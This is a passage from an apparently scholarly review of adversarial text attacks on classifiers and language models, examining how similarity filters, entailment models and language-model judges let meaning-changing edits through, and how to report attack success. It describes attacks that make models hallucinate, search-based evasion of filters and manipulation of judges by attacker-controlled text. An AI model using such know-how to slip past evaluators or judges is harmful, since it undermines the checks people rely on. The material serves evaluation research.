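The paper's main claim is that up to 70% of the attacked texts should be discarded, but its table shows a higher rejection rate on Yelp. There, the figure for successes that passed the USE filter fell from 90.5 to 7.2 after human review, so people rejected 92% of them. SPE did better on every dataset, but people still rejected between 30% and 58% of its successes.

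When the team ran the strict TFAdjusted attack on the same Rotten Tomatoes classifier with USE as the encoder, it succeeded on only 0.3% of reviews. TextFooler with USE had a real success rate of 41.5%, so TFAdjusted missed many attacks that the raters would have accepted. However, the raters' standard was fairly lenient, because they were asked whether two texts had "similar meaning", the kind of question that Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both criticise for inflating ratings. The true figure is probably between 0.3% and 41.5%.

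SPE's advantage may also be narrower than it looks. Some of its classifiers were trained to classify sentiment, one of them on Yelp reviews, and two of the four tests attacked sentiment classifiers. SPE is well suited to rejecting edits that turn praise into criticism, but nothing in its design would lower its score for an edit that moved a restaurant from Paris to Rome, since neither city makes a review more positive. On those two tests, SPE measures whether an edit keeps the label more than whether it keeps the meaning. Its score of 0.95 for "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" fits this reading, because both are praise but only the first is a normal thing to say about a film.

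### How search concentrates the filter's errors

Even a filter with a low error rate can produce a list of successes full of errors. The reason is that an attack does not report a random sample of the texts that pass. The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the candidate edits change the meaning.
2. The filter passes some of these.
3. Among the candidates that pass, those that change the meaning flip the model's output more often than those that keep it.
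4. The attack reports only candidates that flip the output.

If all four are true, edits that change the meaning make up a larger share of the reported successes than of the texts that passed the filter. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack generates 1,000 candidates, of which 900 keep the meaning. The filter passes 95% of these and 20% of the other 100. The model's output flips on 2% of the passing texts that keep the meaning and 60% of those that don't.

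| Stage | Keeps the meaning | Changes the meaning | Share that changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Passed the filter | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Also flipped the output | 17.1 | 12 | 41% |

A researcher who checked a random sample of the texts that passed would find the filter almost perfect, with about one error in 44. But about 41% of the "successes" are invalid. In terms of odds,

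invalid : valid among successes = (invalid : valid among texts that pass) × (flip rate when meaning changes / flip rate when meaning is kept).

Here that is (20/855) × (60/2), or about 0.70, which corresponds to a share of 41%.

The formula implies that as models become more robust, a larger share of the attack's successes can be invalid edits that the filter failed to reject. Suppose a new model changes its prediction on only 0.5% of the edits that keep the meaning and still responds correctly to real changes. The attack now finds about 4 valid successes and the same 12 invalid ones, so 74% of the successes are invalid.

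Morris pointed out in 2020 that when an attack succeeds, the mistake may be the target model's or the filter's. In one of his examples, the target model correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." The attack changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly switches its prediction to contradiction. USE gives the edit a similarity of 0.93, so a typical attack would count this correct answer as an error.

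### Testing the premises

Word substitution almost certainly produces some candidates that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 closest candidates for each word in the embedding space that TextFooler uses. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense according to WordNet, and about one was a synonym in the wrong sense. When BERT filled the gap instead, the average number of correct synonyms was 0.08. These figures are too low because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, but the invented example's 90% is still very generous for word substitution. It would be more realistic for typos.

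Good evidence also shows that filters pass bad edits. USE gives high scores to antonyms, and when He and colleagues ran searches against BERTScore, they found damaging edits that barely lowered the score. Pass rates vary with the threshold and the type of edit, so the 20% in the example is not an estimate.

The claim that changes in meaning flip the output more often is plausible when the edit changes the correct answer, because a good model should then change its answer. The study of human-written attacks by Mozes and colleagues, described earlier, supports the claim fairly directly, because edits that changed the sentiment were more common among those that fooled the classifier than among those that failed.

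But many changes of meaning don't change the correct label. If an edit moves a football match from Madrid to Rome, a topic classifier should still label the article as sport. In Morris's other main example, the antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old" in a film review, and the classifier still correctly labelled the review negative. For tasks like these, the difference in flip rates could be small.

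Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in each news topic. Of the words that TextFooler removed, 67% were most typical of the article's true topic, compared with only 25% of the words it inserted. An attack on a topic classifier therefore tends to succeed by adding words that belong to other topics. The inserted words were also rare, with a median of 18 occurrences in the training data against 736 for the words they replaced. Some predictions may change because the inserted words are rare, which would be a real weakness in the model if those words are fair synonyms.

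At any given threshold, however, Morris's ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the attack that used antonyms to fool the filter. He takes this as a sign that most published successes may be real errors by the target model. The comparison can't establish that, because nobody checked whether the ordinary attack's successes kept the meaning. That attack took its synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and when Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS replacements, 75% were for the wrong sense of the word. The antonym attack also had to make at least three replacements per text, which is harder than getting one bad replacement past the filter.

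The premise that attacks report only texts that flip the output is true by definition. What the table leaves out is that a search tries many candidates for each text. Suppose it tries 100 independent candidates with the invented rates above. Each has a 2.91% chance of passing the filter and flipping the output, so the search succeeds on

1 − (1 − 0.0291)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 95%

of texts, and 41% of these successes are invalid. A perfect filter that rejected every change of meaning and still passed the same good edits would not reduce the success rate to 59% of 95%, or 56%. The search would continue past the bad candidates and often find a good one, succeeding on about 82% of texts. Discarding invalid successes after the search, as Herel and colleagues do, therefore gives a conservative estimate of how often a valid attack exists among the candidates.

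### A recent test with language models

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions so that a language model would give answers that its source document doesn't support. For an attack called GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose new words, they filtered candidates by sentence-embedding similarity during the search. A language-model judge then had to confirm that the original and reworded questions entailed each other. They tried six similarity thresholds on two small models.

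| Similarity threshold | Gemma 3 1B: success before judge (%) | After judge (%) | Llama 3.2 1B: success before judge (%) | After judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 6.7 | 100 | 15.4 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 14.3 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 7.1 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 92.3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 |

At every threshold, the judge rejected at least 75% of the attacks that had passed the similarity filter and fooled the model. The paper's "rejection rate" is as low as 60% because it is the initial success rate minus the final one, without dividing that difference by the initial rate. Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.99 because it gave the highest final success rate for both models. But the percentages appear to be fractions of only 12 to 15 questions, so that choice is based on two or three successful attacks. The high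 rejection rates are much better supported than the ranking of the thresholds.

The judge is also a filter, so its mistakes can accumulate among the successes in the same way. In one published example, GCG changed a question about "the total number of shares of common stock" to one about "the total number per share of common stock". The target model replied that it could not answer from the given passages. The paper presents this as a successful attack, but the reply is reasonable because the edited question no longer makes sense.

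### Averages and circular scores

An average similarity score hides invalid attacks because it mixes them with valid ones. In the invented example, suppose the 17 valid successes average 0.97 in similarity and the 12 invalid ones average 0.95. The overall average is about 0.96, but 29 faithful edits with slightly more unusual synonyms could have the same average.

Average human ratings have the same problem. If 77 texts get a 5 and 23 get a 1, the average is 4.08, which meets the standard of 4 even though people strongly reject almost a quarter of the texts. Morris and colleagues' ratings of about 4 therefore don't show that every TFAdjusted attack was valid. An average rating can also be mistaken for the share of attacks that preserve meaning. Morris's 2020 paper cites the earlier human study as showing that attacks preserve meaning "around 65% of the time", but that study reports average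 ratings. TextFooler's average of 3.28 is 66% of the maximum of 5, which may be where the figure comes from.

When researchers report the same metric they used as a filter, the score confirms only that the filter ran. If an attack rejects every text whose USE similarity to the original is below 0.9, its successes must average at least 0.9, even if every edit reversed the meaning. If the program instead compares each version with the previous one, the final text's similarity to the original can fall below the threshold, as TextFooler shows.

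Reporting a different metric is better only if its errors differ. USE and BERTScore both give high scores to antonyms, so an attack that swaps in an antonym and passes one will often pass the other. *LBA* adds a more independent check by having GPT-4o classify the attacked texts and reporting how often its answer matches the correct label. This tests whether the label is preserved, and could reveal a review whose sentiment was reversed without USE detecting it.

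### When looser constraints are reasonable

Defenders of high success rates can reply that real attackers don't follow academic rules. Morris and colleagues accept that some situations call for fewer or looser constraints than theirs. A spammer doesn't care whether a message is elegant, or even whether it keeps the exact meaning of an earlier draft, as long as people click the link. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), in which one language model writes attacks and another rates their similarity from 1 to 10, makes the related point that raising the similarity threshold limits the success rate, although the rejected texts may still have served the attacker's purpose.

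This is a good reason to drop the requirements that edited text be grammatical or avoid suspicion when the attacker doesn't need them. It can also justify replacing meaning preservation with a weaker requirement. For an attack on an abuse filter, a researcher could ask readers only whether they find the edited text abusive.

The reply does not justify a loose threshold in a study that claims to preserve meaning. The selection argument also still applies, because it holds for any property that a filter checks imperfectly. If the attacked text has to remain abusive, the search will tend to find texts that the filter misclassifies as abusive, and an abuse detector that lets them through will be correct.

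### How to report an attack

Raters should judge a random sample of successful attacks, because the errors collect there. In the invented example, a sample of everything that passed the filter would have missed the problem. The question raters answer and the way the text is displayed should suit the property the researchers claim to preserve. The researchers can then publish the reported success rate, the share of sampled successes that raters judged valid, and the product of the two, as Herel and colleagues do.

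The sample need not be enormous, but its size limits how precise the estimate can be. If people reject 41 of 100 successes, the true share of invalid attacks is probably between 31% and 51%. If they reject none of 30, the true share could still be about 10%. Publishing every original and attacked text, with the model's outputs, the scores and the ratings, lets others recheck the decisions and apply a different standard. In Hauser and colleagues' data, raters gave 24% of TextFooler's replacements more than 5 on a seven-point scale but only 12% more than 6, so the valid share depends heavily on how much agreement a researcher requires.

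Researchers should also report success rates at several thresholds. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), on attacks that make AI systems misdescribe images, does this for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Its threshold measures how closely the description matches the attacker's target, not whether an edit preserved meaning, but the method carries over. For *N* attempted text attacks, let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the similarity between the original and attacked text if the attack fooled the model, and 0 if it didn't. The success rate at threshold *τ* is then

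ASR(*τ*) = (100/*N*) × (number of attempts with *s*<sub>*i*</sub> > *τ*).

Plotting these rates against the threshold shows whether an attack depends on one convenient threshold. The average of the *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is equivalent to the area under that curve, so two very different curves can have the same average.

Calculating the curve by rescoring attacks from a single run takes little compute, but it can understate the success rate at strict thresholds. A search that stops at a similarity of 0.86 might have found a different attack at 0.95 if it had continued. Running the search again at each threshold avoids this, as long as each run has the same limit on how many candidates it can try. *From Insight to Exploit*, for instance, limits the number of feedback rounds, so some of its attacks may fail at high thresholds only because the search ran out of rounds.

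Chiang and Lee recommend testing the filter before using it, on the unusual text that attacks produce. A researcher could take a few hundred originals, make some edits that preserve the meaning and others that reverse it, and publish the filter's pass rate for each type of edit. These are the pass rates used in the selection argument. Calculating the flip rates requires the target model's outputs on the same edits, including the ones that fail to fool it, which most attack papers don't publish.

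## Whether entailment models and language-model judges do better

BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity measure how alike two texts are, but two very similar texts can contradict each other. The main alternatives are language-model judges, like the one Tran used, and entailment models, which estimate the probabilities that one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

### The two-way entailment test

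Two texts are equivalent under this test if each follows from the other. A careful reader would apply it to the test sentences like this:

| Attacked text | Does it follow from S0? | Does S0 follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (adds "not") | No, it contradicts S0 | No, S0 contradicts it | Reject |
| S2 (paraphrase) | Yes, in ordinary use | Yes, in ordinary use | Accept |
| S3 ("are" for "is") | Yes | Yes | Accept |

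All three results are correct, whereas the invented BERTScores ranked the harmless paraphrase last. A strict logician would reject S2 because its meaning differs slightly from the original. Entailment models are usually less strict because they are trained on people's judgments of what a text implies.

If the attacked text doesn't follow from the original, the edit has added or altered something, and if the original doesn't follow from the attacked text, the edit has lost something. Testing entailment in both directions should therefore catch the deletion of "if a doctor adjusts the dose", which barely lowered F1 in the earlier example.

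For the same reason, it can be too strict. An edit that shortens "The hotel was clean and quiet" to "The hotel was clean" fails because the original doesn't follow from the edited version, even if the task is only to decide whether the guest was satisfied. The rewritten battery review fails in the other direction, because the reviewer didn't mention hoping for more in the original.

The test also detects almost no differences in tone. "My grandfather died on Monday" and "My grandfather croaked on Monday" are true in the same circumstances, but the second is flippant. Questions and requests are hard to test too, since they are neither true nor false. A researcher can call two questions equivalent if every correct answer to one also answers the other, but most entailment models were not trained on such pairs.

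The result also depends on how researchers combine the two directions. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 that the shortened hotel review follows from the original and 0.05 that the original follows from the shortened review. With a threshold of 0.5, the pair passes if researchers average the two probabilities (0.515) but fails if they use the lower one (0.05). Averaging can therefore let a pair pass a two-way test when entailment holds in only one direction.

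### Entailment against similarity

Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, turned existing entailment models into metrics and tested them with what they call preference-based attacks. Each test has a reference text, a paraphrase that looks different but keeps the meaning, and a near copy that contains an error. The metric *m* passes if

*m*(reference, paraphrase) > *m*(reference, near copy).

For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase has "markets" instead of "economies", and the near copy has "won't" instead of "will". No human ratings are needed, because the construction determines the right answer. Of the study's twelve kinds of error, nine affect content, including negation, omissions and wrong names, numbers or pronouns. The other three affect fluency: typos, shuffled words and verbs that don't agree with their subjects.

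The table shows the results for English translations. The last two columns give correlations with human ratings of ordinary translations.

| Metric | All errors (% correct) | Content errors (% correct) | Correlation, single sentences | Correlation, whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9 | 27.2 | 0.380 | 0.757 |
| BERTScore | 65.3 | 60.9 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| BLEURT | 74.8 | 79.8 | 0.708 | 0.807 |
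| Entailment (RoBERTa) | 85.0 | 92.1 | 0.451 | 0.756 |
| Entailment (DeBERTa) | 86.6 | 92.3 | 0.439 | 0.770 |

BERTScore was not far above chance on content errors, since random choices would be right half the time. In one example, BERTScore gave 0.982 to a version that called George W. Bush "she" instead of "he", and 0.980 to a fair paraphrase. The RoBERTa entailment model gave them 0.000 and 0.951.

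The entailment models were mostly at chance when comparing a paraphrase with a text containing a fluency error. Chen and Eger count this as a weakness. That is true for a metric of translation quality, but for adversarial edits it may be an advantage. A typo or an error like "He like dogs" usually leaves the meaning intact, so a metric of meaning need not score the paraphrase higher. However, accuracy near 50% doesn't show whether both texts scored high or both scored low, and some fluency errors, such as shuffled words, can change the meaning.

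The models' scores correlated much less well than BERTScore with ratings of single translations, at about 0.45 against 0.62. Chen and Eger suggest that the training data is partly responsible, since entailment datasets contain many simple, artificial sentences. Another likely reason is that translation ratings are graded and partly reflect style, while entailment scores tend towards 0 or 1. The weak correlation matters less for an attack filter, which makes a yes-or-no decision about meaning.

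Text length is a more serious limitation. Accuracy on the constructed errors fell to 72% for the RoBERTa model and 62% for the DeBERTa model when they compared summaries with whole news articles. A method that splits the texts into sentences before applying the RoBERTa model reached only 53%.

### Combining the two kinds of score

Chen and Eger also combined each entailment score *N* with an existing metric *M*, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

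*C* = *wN* + (1 − *w*)*M*

With a weight *w* of 0.2, BERTScore's accuracy on the constructed errors rose from 65% to roughly 81%, a relative gain of about 24%. Its correlation with translation ratings rose by about 4%, also in relative terms. The abstract reports robustness gains of 15% to 30% across the combined metrics. The lower end is for translation, where weights of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, and the upper end is for summaries, where the best weight was 0.8.

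A small weight on the entailment score may not be enough for a filter. In the invented example, the BERTScores after baseline rescaling are 0.75 for S1 and 0.29 for S2. If the entailment model scores them perfectly, at 0 and 1, then setting *w* to 0.2 gives S1 0.60 and S2 0.43, so the reversed advice still scores higher. S2 overtakes S1 only when *w* exceeds about 0.32. Requiring each pair to pass a separate entailment threshold avoids this problem, because a high BERTScore can no longer make up for a contradiction.

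Another difficulty is that the rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores in a batch, so a pair's combined score depends on which other pairs the researcher included. Chen and Eger suggest taking the two limits from datasets already evaluated. A fixed threshold needs limits like these that don't change with each batch.

*D-Judge* (2026) compares a two-way entailment test with human labels on 100 rewritten chatbot responses. People read the prompt and both responses, then decided whether the rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information. They judged that it did for 90% of the rewrites the test accepted, and the test had higher accuracy and recall than embedding similarity. This is encouraging for rewrites, where counting changed words is useless. But two responses can contain equally useful information without saying the same thing, so the result doesn't establish that the test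 measures whether meaning is preserved.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

A trained metric learns from text pairs that people have rated. A model such as BERT processes both texts together, and training adjusts it until its output is close to the human score. BLEURT, which appears in the table above, learned this way from ratings of translations. Unlike BERTScore, such a metric can learn that one word matters more than the twenty around it, but only if the training examples show this.

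In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether legal text keeps its meaning. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Ordinary synonyms can fail this test. Most people would accept "vehicle" for "automobile", but under Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

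JUDGEBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average ratings, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. The comparison favours JUDGEBERT because it uses a French model, while the BERTScore in the study used an English one. The students also agreed little with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and two of the five were much stricter than the others. Another panel might have produced rather different averages. Each test also used only about 90 pairs.

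Beauchemin and colleagues add two sanity checks that need no raters. Identical texts should score at least 99%, and unrelated texts at most 1%. For the second check, they paired sentences from Quebec's automobile insurance law with sentences from its road safety code, so that both used legal language.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Identical pairs passed (%) | Unrelated pairs passed (%) |
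|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 100 | 0 |
| JUDGEBERT, trained on rated pairs only | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| JUDGEBERT, also trained on identical and unrelated pairs | 0.97 (on an enlarged test set) | 100 | 100 |

According to the abstract, JUDGEBERT passes both checks, but only the version trained on identical and unrelated pairs does. The version with the correlation of 0.74 fails both every time. The correlation of 0.97 comes from a test set that also contained such pairs, which are easy to tell apart. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same enlarged set.

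The checks are worth running because a metric that fails them has an obvious fault, but passing proves little. A program that gave 100 to exact copies and 0 to everything else would pass both, though it would reject every paraphrase. Attacked texts fall between identical and unrelated text, and most are closer to identical. The published result that JUDGEBERT never scored a test pair above its human rating also needs checking, because a model fitted to ratings would normally score some pairs too high and others too low.

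### Teaching a metric about "not"

Negation is easy to add to training data because a program can produce it. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a program that turns "I will be there" into "I won't be there" and can also remove a negation. They combined its output with existing collections of contradictory sentences and added a machine paraphrase of each original. Half of the resulting 68,780 pairs were negated and given a score of 0, and half were paraphrased and given a score of 1. They mixed in 9,264 human-rated translations so that the metric would stay sensitive to other errors.

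They used the data to train NegBLEURT, which is based on a very small version of BLEURT, and NegMPNet, which produces sentence embeddings. The table shows each metric's sensitivity to errors planted in translations, and higher figures mean greater sensitivity.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet before training | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
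| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Replaced number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Changed gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

NegBLEURT's figures are generally higher, as the first row shows, but its sensitivity to negation grew far more. Negation now lowers the score by over half as much as an unrelated translation does, up from less than a fifth. NegMPNet improved by a similar amount, and since its "before" column is the same model before training, the training clearly caused the gain.

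The training did little to improve detection of errors it didn't cover. NegMPNet's score still hardly drops when a number is changed, so an attacker who can't insert "not" undetected can still change a dose. Its score also drops less for a wrong name than it did before the training. NegBLEURT penalises a misspelling three times as much as a wrong number, even though the wrong number does more to change the meaning. Its insensitivity to shuffled words probably comes from the small model it was built on, which had the same fault.

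### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge needs no training on rated pairs. The researcher prompts it with both texts and asks for a verdict or a score. To use a score, the researcher also sets a threshold.

A judge's score depends on which differences its prompt treats as important. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) uses a judge to compare image descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, with instructions to give higher scores to texts with the same main subject and to ignore fine-grained details. That may suit image descriptions, but S0 and S1 share a subject and differ in one small word, so the same instructions would encourage a high score for the reversed advice. A prompt for judging meaning preservation should name the details that matter, such as negations, numbers and conditions, and state whether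 tone counts.

*From Insight to Exploit* argues for a language-model judge over BERTScore, using two sentences with opposite meanings as an example. One calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations", and the other calls it a complete failure. BERTScore scored the pair 0.964, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored it 0.82, and GPT-4o scored it 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper adds that BERTScore gives no reason for a score, so it offers a program no guidance on how to improve a rewrite.

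That example is fair, but the study's other example is less convincing. A spam message about a customer service announcement becomes a message about billing changes to a subscription that began on 1 February. BERTScore was 0.83 and encoder similarity 0.29. The new message still gets the reader to call the number, so the study treats these low scores as a failing of the metrics. But the rewrite invents the subscription and the date, so the low scores are reasonable if the claim is that it preserves meaning.

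A judge may also leave part of the scale unused. In the same study, Llama 3 70B gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs a 6 or more, and never used 3, 4 or 5. The researchers took this gap as a sign of a sharp division and set the threshold at 6, though a threshold of 3 would have accepted the same pairs. The ten-point scale worked more like a yes-or-no answer, with some grading among the pairs judged similar. The gap shows that the model separated the pairs clearly, but doesn't show that it classified them correctly.

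Manual inspection suggests that the rewrites Llama scored highly often didn't keep the original meaning. Many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. Some high-scoring rewrites of fake news contained fictional scenarios. A two-way entailment test is designed to catch both missing and added content. The study recommends GPT-4o as the judge instead of Llama, and used a threshold of 7 for it.

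A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging the scores from several runs, taking a majority vote, or setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. None of these methods removes consistent errors, so a judge that misses a changed date will probably miss it on every run.

### A judge paired with edit distance

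Tran describes one of the newest designs, in the October 2026 paper on the *perturber* catalogue. Llama 3.3 70B judged 313 pairs of texts three times each at temperature zero, and a program measured the edit distance between the texts in each pair. Edit distance shows how much the edits changed the wording, which matters because a high rate of "same meaning" verdicts is unimpressive if the texts are almost identical.

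Tran considered embedding similarity for this role and rejected it. Across the edits, its rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, so it would largely have repeated them. Edit distance was more independent of the verdicts, with a correlation of −0.37, though Tran overstates this by calling it "nearly orthogonal".

Independence is a good reason to report both numbers, but edit distance doesn't measure whether a verdict is correct. A judge that answered "same" to everything would look excellent on heavily edited texts. A negative control is a better check for that. The judge gave "same meaning" verdicts to 15% of edits that deliberately changed the content and 67% of edits meant to preserve it, so it does distinguish between them.

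It is less clear how well the judge distinguishes rewrites that keep the meaning from those that change it. The pairs came from only six source texts, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. In one published example, the judge called the question "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France" the same. The printed rewrite is cut off, so the missing text may justify that verdict.

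### Agreement with people on edited text

Studies that compare judges with people usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both voted independently at their usual rates. It describes values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate and higher ones as strong. Kappa can collapse when one answer dominates. If a person and a judge each call 95% of pairs equivalent, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Actual agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.16.

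The most direct evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose attacks reworded questions. Two people rated 150 attacked examples using the same instructions as the language-model judge. On whether the meaning was the same, the judge agreed with each person (kappa 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.63).

That is a good result for a judge, but the error rate is still sizeable. The judge's precision was 0.815 against one person's answers and 0.893 against the other's. If "equivalent" is the positive answer, the first person rejected about 19% of the pairs that the judge accepted, and the second rejected about 11%. These shares could be higher among successful attacks, for the reasons given in the previous section.

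*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models on reworded and misspelled benchmark questions, reports stronger agreement on edits that did not come from a search. Its GPT-4o judge rated paraphrases on a five-point scale, and those ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.678 with the average ratings of three people. In a separate check of whether edits had removed crucial information, the judge agreed with people in 94% of cases.

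The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because the judge found only five failures in 2,400 samples. A program that approved everything would have given almost the same answers. If the samples that people checked were typical, most of the 6% disagreement must come from edits that people rejected and the judge accepted. According to the study, agreement statistics are unstable when nearly all the answers are the same.

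A stricter procedure has the opposite fault of rejecting too many correct edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two judges on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews in which an edit was supposed to change only the opinion of the food or the service. A pair was kept only if both judges accepted it. This filter removed 84% of the edits that people had labeled as failures and raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%. But it also removed half of the correct edits, some of them for faults that the human labels didn't cover.

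In the same study, researchers planted new errors in accepted reviews. Garbled text and changed occupations passed both judges at most 10% of the time. Minor changes of fact passed 52% to 88% of the time, partly because the rules allowed small differences and partly because some changes were trivial. When the researchers showed the judges unmodified pairs in a new order, the judges accepted only 86% to 94% of those they had accepted before, so up to one in seven acceptances depended on something other than the texts.

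### Prompts, shared blind spots and manipulation

The choice of judge can matter as much as the prompt. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models annotated medical answers with identical prompts, and the average kappa between them was 0.118. Although the task was not a comparison of meaning, the result suggests that language-model judges should not be treated as interchangeable. A study should name the model and its version and print the full prompt.

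Using one model for several jobs can introduce errors that the scores don't reveal. A model that judges its own rewrite may approve a change in meaning that came from misreading the original. The Llama fragments may be an example, since the same model wrote and scored them. A judge that is also the target can make the opposite error. If a typo makes it misread a question, it may label the typo a change in meaning, and a valid attack goes uncounted. Tran used different models for rewriting and judging. Sharma and colleagues used one of their target models as the judge, a risk they acknowledge and examine.

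Attacked text may also differ from the text on which a judge did well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's output is harmful, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Many judges that did well on ordinary data were close to chance on attacked outputs, depending on the model under attack. Averaging several judges didn't fix this. However, judging harmfulness is different from judging whether meaning is preserved, and the agreement that Sharma and colleagues found shows that such a drop in accuracy isn't inevitable.

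A judge also reads text that an attacker controls. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that submitted text can manipulate judges' scores of answer quality, and that the risk depends heavily on the prompt and the model. BERTScore and entailment models don't follow instructions, so they are less exposed to this manipulation, though an attacker can still find their errors by searching.

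Researchers can test a judge before an experiment, as Chiang and Lee recommend for filters. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that tests a judge with rewrites that should reverse its verdict, and with paraphrases and layout changes that should not. If a judge reliably detects an added "not" but misses wrong doses, an average over all the rewrites could hide that failure.

### The methods side by side

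| | BERTScore | Two-way entailment | Trained metrics | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low; about 190 pairs a second in its original tests | Low; two passes of a fairly small model per pair | Low to run, but someone must collect or build training pairs | Highest; one call to a large model per verdict, more with repeated sampling |
| Repeatability | High with fixed settings | High with a fixed model | High with a fixed model | Lower; 86–94% of acceptances survived a new order in *Decodability Is Not Validity* |
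| Catches best | Nonsense and obviously different words | Negation, wrong names and numbers in short texts | Errors that the training pairs contain | Opposites and garbled text; other errors depend on the prompt |
| Often misses | Antonyms, numbers, a single "not" | Changes of tone; errors in long texts | Errors that the training pairs lack | Small changes of fact; sometimes missing or invented content |
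| Evidence from attacked text | Mostly poor: people rejected 43–92% of the successes it passed in the tests by Herel and colleagues | Good on constructed errors (Chen and Eger), which did not come from a search | Planted errors for NegBLEURT; none for JUDGEBERT | Moderate agreement with two people on 150 examples (Sharma and colleagues) |

The last row compares different kinds of test, so it doesn't rank the four methods. For short factual texts, the evidence fairly clearly favours entailment models over BERTScore. A language-model judge is the more natural choice for questions, long rewrites and tasks where tone matters, provided people check it on the same kind of text.

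Requiring a pair to pass both an entailment test and a language-model judge can help if their errors differ. Suppose the entailment test wrongly accepts 10% of damaging edits and the judge wrongly accepts 15%. Only 1.5% pass both if the errors are independent, but 10% do if the judge also accepts every damaging edit that the entailment test accepts.
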